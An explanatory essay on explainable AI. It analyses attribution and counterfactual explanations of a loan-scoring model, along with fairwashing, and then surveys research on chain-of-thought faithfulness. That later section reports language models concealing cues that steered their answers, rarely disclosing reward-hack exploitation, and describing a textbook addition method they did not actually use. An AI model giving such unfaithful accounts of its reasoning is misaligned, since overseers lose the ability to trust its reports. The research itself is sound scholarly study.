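A bank can keep a complete record of how a statistical model scored a loan applicant and still have nothing useful to tell her. MYCIN's record consisted of rules that a doctor could read, but a large neural network's consists of millions of multiplications, none of which is by itself a reason to refuse a loan. Researchers have written separate programs that query a model from outside and summarise how it treats a particular person. Most of these programs produce either a feature attribution, which divides the score among the entries in her file, or a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for her to get the loan.

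Critics often complain that such summaries misdescribe the model, and sometimes they do. But a bank can also mislead an applicant using only true summaries. This is easiest to see with a model so simple that it doesn't need a separate program to explain it.

### One refusal, several main reasons

Until now the loan example has simply stipulated that the applicant's recent move lowered her score most. Suppose instead that the bank uses this invented formula, with income in units of €10,000:

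$$\text{score} = 4 \times \text{income} + 3 \times \text{years at address} - 6 \times \text{missed payments}$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 10. The applicant earns €30,000, has lived at her address for one year and has missed two payments, so she scores 12 + 3 − 12 = 3.

To say which entry lowered her score most, someone first has to decide what the score is lower than. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, which is usually the average of some comparison group. When the score is a weighted sum and the entries vary independently of each other, each entry contributes:

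$$\text{weight} \times (\text{her value} - \text{average value})$$

For example, if approved applicants earn €50,000 on average, her income contributes 4 × (3 − 5) = −8. The table gives the results for three groups the bank might choose.

| Comparison group | Group averages (income, years at address, missed payments) | Income | Address | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants | €50,000, 4, 0 | −8 | −9 | **−12** |
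| All applicants | €45,000, 2, 1.5 | **−6** | −3 | −3 |
| Existing borrowers | €35,000, 5, 1.5 | −2 | **−12** | −3 |

The contributions in each row add up exactly to the difference between her score and that group's average. Yet the main reason for her low score is missed payments in the first row, income in the second and her recent move in the third. The bank could defend any of these comparisons. Approved applicants are the people she wanted to join, a comparison with all applicants shows what was unusual about her, and existing borrowers are the people whose repayments the bank has seen. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan report in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) that even the official guidance on US credit rules suggests two different comparison groups.

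The choice can determine whether she discovers a mistake. Suppose the two missed payments belong to a stranger with a similar name. She would score 15 without them and get the loan. If the bank compares her with all applicants and reports only the largest factor, it will truthfully tell her that her income counted most against her, and she will have no reason to check the payments.

### How attribution works in complicated models

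Few machine-learning models are simple weighted sums. If a model penalises missed payments more heavily in people who have just moved, it is unclear how much of the penalty to attribute to the move. SHAP, a popular attribution program, divides such effects among a model's inputs using the Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

Babic and colleagues illustrate the method behind SHAP with a shared cab. Alice has a better customer rating than Bob. If she books first, the ride costs $10, and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders, Alice is responsible for $7.50 of the $20 fare and Bob for $12.50. In SHAP, the entries in a file take the place of the passengers, and the model's score takes the place of the fare. The program measures how much each entry changes the score when added to different combinations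 of the others, then averages the results. It does this by comparing the applicant's file with a reference group, which the bank still has to choose.

The Shapley value is a principled way to divide a total, but not the only one. LIME, another widely used program, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file and scores them with the model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving the most influence to the copies most like her file, and presents the weights as the explanation.

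Babic and colleagues object that LIME would find different weights for another refused applicant, because a straight line can closely match a curve near one point but not everywhere. This is a problem if the first applicant mistakes the explanation for the bank's general rule, or plans a change so large that the line no longer fits her case. It is not a problem if everyone treats the explanation as a description of cases very similar to hers.

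### What would have got her the loan

Counterfactual explanations avoid the question of which entry mattered most. The applicant was 7 points short, and each of these changes would have been enough by itself:

- no missed payments, which would have given her a score of 15
- an income of €47,500
- 3⅓ years at her address

Each of these is exact, and the bank can confirm it by changing one number in her file and running the model again. It could also combine smaller changes, such as one fewer missed payment and €2,500 more income.

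The number of possible explanations grows with the number of entries. Bordt and colleagues examined the German Credit dataset, a standard collection of loan records with 20 facts about each borrower, and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person under a common type of model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) suggests that better software will not remove this problem. It proves results about five types of counterfactual, which fall into two forms. Counterfactuals that give necessary reasons are short and informative but may not exist, while those that give sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous.

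Programs usually deal with this by looking for the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Comparing €17,500 with 2⅓ years requires a common scale for money and time, which is often created by dividing each change by how much that entry typically varies in the data. If incomes typically vary by €20,000 and time at an address by three years, the changes come to 0.88 and 0.78, so the program recommends that the applicant stay where she is. If incomes among another bank's customers typically vary by €30,000, the first figure falls to 0.58 and the program recommends that she earn more. Neither calculation considers which change would be easier for her.

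### Advice that assumes nothing else changes

Barocas and colleagues argue that this kind of advice depends on assumptions that providers rarely notice or defend. One is that a change to an entry corresponds to something a person can do. The applicant can't undo missed payments. She can raise her income, but perhaps only by taking a job in another town, which would reduce her time at her address to zero. With €47,500 she would then score 7, and the bank would refuse her again, because she would now need €55,000. If she instead stayed at her address for a year, €40,000 would be enough.

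*Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) partly remedies this by requiring a counterfactual explanation to specify what it holds fixed. The bank would have to say "€47,500, provided you don't move and your record of missed payments stays the same." Otherwise, an applicant who hears only about income may not know that the bank considers her address.

The advice also assumes that the model will stay the same. Banks retrain credit models regularly, so the applicant might wait 2⅓ years and find that time at an address no longer counts. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues have therefore proposed treating a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed. Some models also reward a change only up to a point. Barocas and colleagues imagine one that favours people who have spent two to four years in a job over those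 who have spent five or more, so someone who stayed longer than advised could end up worse off.

A loan decision also usually involves setting an interest rate, not just approving or refusing the application. If the bank tells a borrower what to change to qualify at a high rate, she may not realise that a different change would have got her a lower one. The bank chooses which rate its advice assumes, and it could choose the most profitable one.

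To know which advice would help the applicant, even a well-meaning bank would have to know that she moved to look after her father, and perhaps much else about her life. People tell lawyers such things, but lawyers have a duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders generally don't. The bank could instead offer her a long list of options and let her choose, but each option reveals something about the formula. From the two figures above, anyone can work out that €10,000 of income is worth 1⅓ years at an address, and with enough such answers customers could reconstruct the whole model. A bank that wants to protect its model will therefore keep the list short, so it will still be deciding which options she sees.

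### When the methods disagree

The programs also disagree with one another. Bordt and colleagues ran four attribution methods on the same model for the same person in a public income dataset. The methods produced visibly different rankings, and at least two put different entries first. Fleisher (2023), in *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, calls such disagreement one of the biggest problems for explanation methods.

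Some of the disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. LIME estimates how small changes to an applicant's file would affect the model's output, while SHAP compares the file with other people's, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. But an applicant who gets a letter saying "the main factor was your income" can't tell which of these it describes.

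Explanations also vary between models that perform equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashōmon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) compared the SHAP explanations of various high-performing models trained on five public datasets. The explanations varied a lot with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the researchers added data. Combining several models often improved agreement too.

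Poiret and colleagues recommend looking for a consensus among models. This is sensible for a scientist who wants to know what predicts diabetes, but less relevant to the loan applicant. Her bank used one model, and if that model relied on her address, it doesn't help her to learn that nine others would have relied on her income.

### Why opposed interests matter

Bordt and colleagues use these ambiguities to argue that after-the-fact explanations fail where the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. They argue that a complicated model's decision can be summarized in many defensible ways, none of which is the unique true reason for it. The bank can pick whichever summary is hardest to challenge, and no outsider can prove that it should have picked another.

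They identify several choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the reference group, and the exact model the bank trains. The choice of model is the hardest to police. In one of their tests, on diabetes data, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, yet their explanations could differ even for people who received the same prediction. In another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model worked for a second. A bank could honestly say it chose a model for its accuracy, even if it also preferred the explanations that model produced.

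In one experiment on a breast-cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of model trained on random labels. So an examiner who sees only the explanations may not notice that a model has learned nothing.

They conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly. She could, for instance, submit pairs of files that differ only in sex, or compare approval rates across groups. Even with full access to the code and training data, she could not determine which explanation was correct, though she could check whether the bank had implemented its method properly.

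The score in the invented loan formula has a complete and exact explanation that fits on one line, so the claim that no true reason exists needs qualifying. The ambiguity appears only when the bank reduces three contributions to one "main reason" or picks one change from several. For a large model, the complete explanation is too long for anyone to read, so somebody has to shorten it, and Bordt and colleagues are right that the model doesn't determine how. That is a reason not to let an interested party shorten it however it likes, but it doesn't make every shortened explanation useless.

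*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes how people also select some causes and leave out the rest when they explain things to each other, depending on what the explanation is for. This is a problem for the applicant because the bank's purpose in explaining may differ from theirs.

### Fairwashing and explanation hacking

Companies may choose explanations that serve their own interests. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that lends mostly to one demographic group without justification. The bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with twice the income, rather than that she would have got it if she had belonged to that group. Both statements may be true of the model, but only the statement about group membership would alert her to discrimination. The paper also mentions avoiding blame and keeping out unwanted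 applicants as motives for choosing one explanation over another. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities* considers what would happen if companies earned advertising revenue from explanations. They might explain more decisions, but a bank paid by a training college would have a reason to tell people that they needed a qualification.

*Fairwashing* (2019) gave its name to a related practice, in which a provider explains an unfair model by presenting a fairer-looking stand-in. The researchers wrote a program to search for simple sets of rules that imitated a model's decisions and scored well on a measure of fairness. Their experiments on real datasets showed that such stand-ins could be found.

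A made-up example shows why a high rate of agreement offers little protection. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. A stand-in that refuses ten of those men and approves ten more women will approve 50 of each. It still agrees with the model on 180 of the 200 decisions, so the bank can truthfully advertise 90% agreement. Yet the stand-in differs from the model in exactly the cases where the model was unfair.

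In 2021, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that such stand-ins can also work for people outside the group the provider originally set out to explain, and can transfer from one model to another. They concluded that fairwashing would be hard to detect in practice, and proposed estimating the risk by calculating how fair or unfair a stand-in could look while still imitating the model closely. In the example, a stand-in with 90% agreement could show a gap between men and women of anywhere from 0 to 40 percentage points, so a regulator who knew this would learn almost nothing from a stand-in that showed no gap.

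Other researchers manipulated the standard programs directly. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites 2020 work in which Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important factor in a decision. Sullivan also cites 2021 work which found that some counterfactual programs can reach different answers in ways that allow manipulation. Since then, researchers have proposed tests for manipulated explanations, and Bordt and colleagues think code review could catch some explicit attacks. It would not catch a bank that merely chose a convenient method or model. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* introduces new types of counterfactual explanation but leaves their robustness to future work, so the problem remains open for newer methods too.

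A provider can mislead people without any of these techniques, and even while trying to help. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that the trend towards recourse explanations, which give people feasible steps towards a better result, has ethical downsides and can lead to what they call explanation hacking.

In the loan case, a bank could decide to mention only factors that applicants can change. The applicant would then hear about her income but not her missed payments, even though these lowered her score by 12 points, as much as her income raised it. She would probably conclude that she needed to earn more, and would have no reason to ask whether two missed payments should count so heavily. Barocas and colleagues raise a more serious version of this problem. If a decision depended largely on race, an explanation limited to changeable factors would omit what made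 the decision wrong.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh think explanations should promote understanding instead. This is a better goal for someone who may want to object, though an applicant who needs a loan next month might reasonably care more about the €47,500 figure. The bank can give her both, but it shouldn't present advice about her next application as an explanation of why it refused this one.

### Should banks and hospitals use models people can read?

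The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that institutions should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and build ones that people can understand directly. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* quotes her central argument that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that differs from the model must therefore be wrong about it somewhere.

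Rudin's argument against stand-ins is strong. According to Sullivan, a 2019 comparison of attribution methods found that the best one only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining, and LIME often did worse. But the argument doesn't apply to every after-the-fact explanation. "You would have got the loan with an income of €47,500" is an exact statement about the bank's model that the bank can check, rather than an imperfect copy of the model. Its weakness, which Rudin's argument does not address, is that the bank chose it from many others.

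Readable models don't automatically remove that choice either. The invented loan formula is as readable as a model could be, and the bank could still mislead the applicant through its choice of comparison group. She benefits from the formula's simplicity only if the bank shows it to her, or at least to someone who can check the letter for her.

Babic and colleagues point out that readable models for images and text are hard to build, and that a simple model which performs as well as the complex one may not exist. This is a reasonable excuse for a hospital that analyses X-rays, but a weaker one for a bank whose data already consists of labelled entries such as income, especially since Buijsman reports no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The bank should at least have to show that it tried a readable model and how much accuracy it would have lost by using it.

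### The defence from medicine

Joshua Hatherley, Lauritz Aastrup Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) that doctors can benefit from after-the-fact explanations even though these only approximate a model's workings. An explanation might help a doctor predict how a different test result would change the model's output. They also cite a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray.

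They recommend combining the explanation with "institutional explanations", which cover how and why a company designed the system, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's intended users. Doctors should also know how reliable the system is, what data it learned from and in which unusual cases it tends to fail. To reduce the risk of a misleading explanation, they suggest combining several.

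This defence is persuasive for a radiologist, who can check for herself whether the highlighted area contains a lesion. Her goals also match, or nearly match, those of the people who supply the explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept after-the-fact explanations in such settings. The loan applicant, however, can't inspect the bank's evidence, and the bank may not want her challenge to succeed.

Hatherley and colleagues also recognise that a justification can't guide anyone's actions if it only hides the real reason, like the clerk's remark about income. If a manager says he rejected a proposal for lack of money but was really worried about how it would affect his own job, finding the money won't change his mind.

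### Explanations as idealisations

Will Fleisher's defence is more ambitious, because it treats some inaccuracy as a virtue. Scientists deliberately describe some things inaccurately. The ideal gas law, for example, assumes that gas particles do not interact, and it helps people understand how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Fleisher argues that a program such as LIME simplifies a complicated model in a similar way, showing which factors made no important difference and drawing attention to the pattern that matters in a particular case. On this view, an explanation can give someone real understanding even though it works differently from the model and sometimes gives different results.

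Sullivan accepts the comparison but asks when such a distortion succeeds. Her example of a failure is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it treated nitrogen from roads as if it spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The Dutch health institute later removed this simplification because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The ideal gas law's simplification succeeds, at least at low pressure and high temperature, because the interactions it ignores have almost no effect on the result under those conditions.

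According to one influential account of idealisation, a simplification may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. Sullivan applies this rule to the leading attribution and counterfactual methods and finds that they often violate it.

The loan formula shows that the rule is hard to apply, because whether an entry made a difference depends on which average the bank compares it with. Suppose the bank wants to leave the applicant's address out of its explanation. If she had lived there for two years, the average for all applicants, she would have scored 6 and still been refused, so by that standard the address made no difference and the bank may leave it out. If she had lived there for four years, the average for approved applicants, she would have scored 12 and got the loan, so the address did make a difference. The same is true of every other entry. Changing any one of them to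 the average for all applicants leaves her below 10, while changing it to the average for approved applicants gets her the loan.

The analogy with science is also weakest when the explanation reaches the loan applicant. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and they use other equations there. The applicant doesn't know when LIME fails. Sullivan's framework therefore covers how a method simplifies a model, what the simplification is for, which values and rules govern it, and how the provider presents it to users. A simplification that helps engineers debug a model may deceive an applicant who reads it in a letter about her loan.

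### What each defence requires a provider to disclose

Each of these defences works only if recipients know certain things about the explanation. The table sets out what follows from the arguments above. Counterfactual advice has a separate row because its main problem is selection rather than inaccuracy.

| Approach | Method | Baseline | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | The formula, the cut-off and the entries in the person's file | The comparison group, if the provider names a main factor | How often the model's predictions are wrong |
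| Post-hoc explanation for clinicians | Which program produced it, and what it can and can't show | What the program compared this patient's data with | The system's error rates, gaps in its training data and the cases where it tends to fail |
| Idealisation | What the explanation simplifies, and for what purpose | The comparison that determines which factors made a difference | How often the explanation and the model disagree, and about whom |
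| Counterfactual advice | How the provider chose this change from the alternatives | What has to stay the same for the advice to work | How long the advice will hold, and whether the provider will honour it |

The words "about whom" are included to address fairwashing, because an overall agreement rate of 90% is reassuring only if the disagreements don't cluster around one group of people.

A bank that discloses its method and baseline still gets to choose them. It should fix both before it receives any applications and use them for everyone, so that it can't look for a convenient explanation each time it refuses someone. A regulator could go further and choose them itself. Bordt and colleagues would reply that the bank still controls the model, and that anyone with enough access to check the explanations would do better to test the model. That is good advice for an examiner looking for discrimination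 across thousands of decisions, but the applicant has only her own file and no way to run the model. If the bank shows her all three entries along with the formula, though, she can redo the sum, and she is the person most likely to notice that the missed payments aren't hers.

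## Whether language models report how they reached an answer

The applicant could check the bank's formula because it fits on one line. Suppose the bank replaces it with a language model that reads her whole file and recommends a decision. Nobody can redo that calculation by hand, but the model can write a fluent account of why it recommended refusal. Many researchers treat such text as showing how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examines papers that use chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer, as if reasoning aloud. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 such papers from the previous year also treated that text as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

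### Text written before the answer and text written after it

To get an account from the model, the bank can have it write a chain of thought before its recommendation, or ask it afterwards to explain the recommendation, which produces a self-explanation.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes each one from all the text so far. The chain of thought can therefore affect the recommendation that follows it. But Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, point out that writing the reasoning first does not make it the cause of the answer. The model also has the applicant's file, and something in the file could determine the recommendation. The chain could then support that recommendation without having affected it.

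A language model produces a self-explanation after it has made the recommendation, so the explanation cannot have affected the recommendation. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, describes the explanation as another run of the model. MYCIN looked up its history tree when a doctor asked why, whereas a language model predicts what text should come next, and nothing in that procedure makes it consult a record of the earlier computation.

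Training doesn't guarantee a true account either. Developers train models to predict text, give correct answers and write responses that people like, and a model can do all of these while misdescribing how it reached its answer. So researchers have to test whether each kind of text is faithful.

### The hint test

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known test in 2023. A researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives the measure as a fraction:

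$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{answers the cue changed, where the text acknowledges the cue}}{\text{all answers the cue changed}}$$

Suppose a researcher asks 200 questions and the cue moves 40 answers to the option it suggests. If 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the cue, the rate is 25%. The other 160 questions don't count because there was no influence to report.

Turpin and colleagues found that cues of this kind influenced models' answers even when the models' chains of thought never mentioned the cues. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes this result as evidence against a simple picture in which the question determines the chain and the chain determines the answer. The question evidently also affects the answer without going through the chain.

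In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it affected the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that omitted the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so readers can't take length as a sign of candour. When further training taught models to exploit hints more often, they still disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

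Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 exam questions with six kinds of cue. One kind only reordered the options, so it gave the models no text to mention. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chains of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size predicted it poorly. Young also scored the same chains by searching for keywords and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

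| Cue | What it told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
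| Unethical information | Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Going by the Sonnet column, models disclose rule-breaking more readily than social pressure. Young suggests that training may encourage them to flag ethical violations. A study he cites, by Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers, found something similar on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is bad for the loan applicant, because the decision on her loan is more likely to be influenced by a branch manager's note saying he has a bad feeling about her than by something like a stolen answer key.

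The two right-hand columns differ widely on the professor cue. The keyword search counted any chain that mentioned a professor, while the Sonnet judge decided whether the chain relied on the professor to reach its answer. A chain that reads "a professor favours B, but let me work it out" and then arrives at B counts under the keyword search but may not count under the judge. Young's figures don't support his claim that the relative rankings hold up under both procedures. The professor cue has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other, and Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models under the Sonnet judge and first under the other procedure.

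The rates also don't carry over between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit cues, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A percentage for a model's faithfulness therefore means very little without details of the cue and the judge used to produce it.

The test has other weaknesses. A model that was unsure between two options might have switched without the cue, in which case its chain of thought had no influence to report. The test also works only if models use the cues. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time unless the prompt pushed it to use them. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* defends such tests,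 but quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude Opus 4 used clues much less often than earlier models, which made the company's existing assessments less informative.

### Is an omission unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete. A model's computation is spread over a vast number of small operations, so any short narrative must leave most of them out. They applied other measures to chains that had failed the hint test. One was to replace the whole chain with three dots and see whether the answer changed. If it did, the chain had influenced the answer. In some models, more than half of these chains counted as faithful on another measure.

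The objection is right that leaving out the professor doesn't make the rest of the chain false. But the three-dots measure can't show that the chain isn't misleading. Suppose the model writes that the applicant's income is modest and her savings are low, and both did affect the recommendation. If the branch manager's note changed the outcome, she gets an accurate list that omits the most contestable reason.

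### Does the answer depend on the chain?

Lanham and colleagues altered the chain of thought, rather than adding a cue to the question, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

In one example, a question states that 30% of an imaginary people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% partway through its chain of thought and let it continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model used the altered figure even though the question still contained the right one.

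The researchers also cut chains short after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. On algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions without a chain, so it had little need for one. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their chains. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors into chains, to study how task difficulty affects whether the answer depends on the chain.

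In two more experiments, they looked for hidden reasoning. When they replaced the chain of thought with rows of dots, accuracy was no better than with no chain at all, so the chain's benefit didn't come simply from extra computing time. When they paraphrased the chain, accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't come from information encoded in the choice of words. These results come from a single 2023 model and don't rule out either effect in later ones.

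Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran a simpler version on newer models, using 100 school maths problems. He compared each model's answer after reasoning with the answer it gave when told to reply with a number only. The two differed for 54% of problems with GPT-5.2, 44% with DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% with Gemini-3-flash. These figures call for caution, because Claude's rose from 27% to 89% when Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one. The model wrote each chain in the same way, so the increase probably reflects the change in measurement more than the model's behaviour.

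Even a perfect measure of how much an answer depends on the chain of thought would not show whether the chain is faithful. Someone who knows by heart that seven eights are 56 can still explain correctly why it is true, and a model that would have refused the applicant without the chain may still cite the right reason. An answer may also depend heavily on a chain that never mentions what steered it. These tests are good at exposing chains that had no effect on the answer, but they can't establish that the other chains are faithful.

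### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

A chain that affects the answer may run to hundreds of steps, and a reader will naturally look for the important ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text reveals them. They borrowed a measure called advantage from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Let $s$ be the text so far and $a$ the next step. Then

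$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability that the model, continuing from $s$, reaches the same final answer as it originally did, and $Q(s,a)$ is that probability once the step $a$ has been added. The researchers estimated both by having the model continue 50 times from each point, and called a step consequential if it moved the probability by more than 0.1.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks that look equally important on the page. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup, had no effect on the probability. After the second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

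Only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set were consequential, and Du and colleagues asked language models to identify them from the text. The best model they used without special training did better than chance, but reached only about a ninth of the score attainable given the noise in the estimates. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the attainable score when the final answer was wrong and only 10–20% when it was right, which suggests that obvious mistakes are easier to spot than the steps that make a solution work.

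The judges were language models, so the study doesn't measure how well people would do. The chains also came from small models, mostly working on maths. A step with zero advantage may still be logically necessary. If the model was certain to work out part of a sum anyway, writing that part down changes no probabilities, even though the answer depends on it.

Du and colleagues also used their measure to test the effect of a cue. They gave a small model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and suggested the opposite verdict. The cue reduced the share of the model's chains with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%. With the cue, the model usually adopted the suggested verdict, and its reasoning mostly did not affect its answer.

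### Changing the factor that the model named

The bank could use a more direct check. If the model wrote that it recommended refusal because the applicant's income was low, the bank can raise the income in a copy of her file and run the model again. If the recommendation stays the same, the stated reason did not decide the matter. This is a self-consistency test, because it compares what the model does with its own description of what it does. (Mehta uses the same term for something else, taking a majority vote among several answers.)

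Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose training models to pass such tests. Developers usually score each response separately, and no single response can reveal that a model said one thing and did another. Pres and colleagues would add a function $\phi$ that looks at several responses together and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The developer then trains the model to maximise

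$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual training objective, here written so that higher is better, $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average consistency score, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. For a chain of thought, the extra term penalises the model whenever changing the factor it called decisive fails to have the effect its reasoning implied.

They keep the ordinary objective in the formula because a model could otherwise learn to write statements so cautious that nothing could contradict them. They also acknowledge that insisting on consistency may make models worse at tasks that need flexibility, and they cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

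The developer can remove an inconsistency by correcting the description to match the behaviour or by changing the behaviour to match the description. Pres and colleagues welcome both, but they are very different for the applicant. If the bank retrains its model until income does decide cases like hers, the explanation becomes true of future applicants, but it was still false when she received it.

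A model can also pass the test with a wrong account of its own workings. The test requires only that the account predict the output, and two quite different procedures can produce the same outputs.

### How Claude added two numbers

Addition shows this clearly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which internal features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, and how these features affected one another. They also interfered with the features to see what changed.

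When asked to add 36 and 59, the model answered 95. Some of its features estimated the rough size of the total, while others worked out the last digit, much as if they had looked up that a 6 and a 9 give a 5. The model combined the two results. But when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

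Testing the model on new sums would not have exposed the mismatch between its explanation and its method, because carrying the 1 always gives the right answer. The researchers could see it only by looking inside the model. The mismatch probably arose because the model learned to explain addition from what people write about it, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method reduced its errors.

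One could defend the model's reply as a justification, though the researchers wanted an explanation. A teacher who asks a pupil "how did you get 95?" often wants a method that shows 95 is correct, and the school method does show that. This defence works for arithmetic, where anyone can verify the result, but it would not help the loan applicant, who has no independent way to check that refusing her was correct.

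Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a post about the same research, describes a more worrying maths example that fits the definition of a rationalisation almost exactly. Claude first settled on the number the calculation should produce, then found steps that would lead to it.

These are individual cases in particular models, and the tracing method gives a simplified picture of the model. They show that a fluent account can be wrong about the process behind a correct answer, but not how often this happens.

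### Can models observe their own states?

Asking a model about its inner workings can't settle whether it knows anything about them, because a good guess may read the same as a real observation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state to be reported. He found the pattern of internal activity that represents a particular concept, added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed anything. The concept was not in the text, so rereading the conversation would not have helped the model identify it.

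Sometimes the models detected that something was there and named it correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall their earlier internal states and distinguish them from the text they had read. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, and that less sophisticated models did much worse. Nobody had trained the models to do this. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* adds that the models often made up details about the experience that the researchers couldn't verify, and quotes Lindsey calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

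This is the best evidence that a language model's statements about itself can depend on its internal states rather than on what people usually say. It is still far from what the bank needs, because noticing a foreign pattern that a researcher has just inserted is different from knowing which of 50 ordinary facts in a file led to a recommendation. Because the success rate is only one in five, the bank would also still have to check every report by other means.

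Models do better on some questions about themselves. Young cites a finding by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that models can predict whether they will answer a question correctly. Pres and colleagues describe a growing number of attempts to train models to report their uncertainty, their habits and even their internal computations. Reports of uncertainty are easy to check. If a model reports about 70% accuracy on maths questions, someone can give it 100 of them and count the correct answers. The model may have learned this from its record rather than by observing itself, but that doesn't matter to a user deciding how far to trust it.

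### Are these texts explanations at all?

Sarkar thinks it is a mistake to call a language model's account of its own output an "explanation". He reserves that word for accounts with a real connection to the process they describe, and calls the model's account an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside that process. The model can't draw on its parameters, training data or earlier internal activity when it writes the account, so in his view the account cannot reflect them. He also rejects "rationalisation", because someone who rationalises has at least reflected on their conduct, while the model only produces text in the form of a justification.

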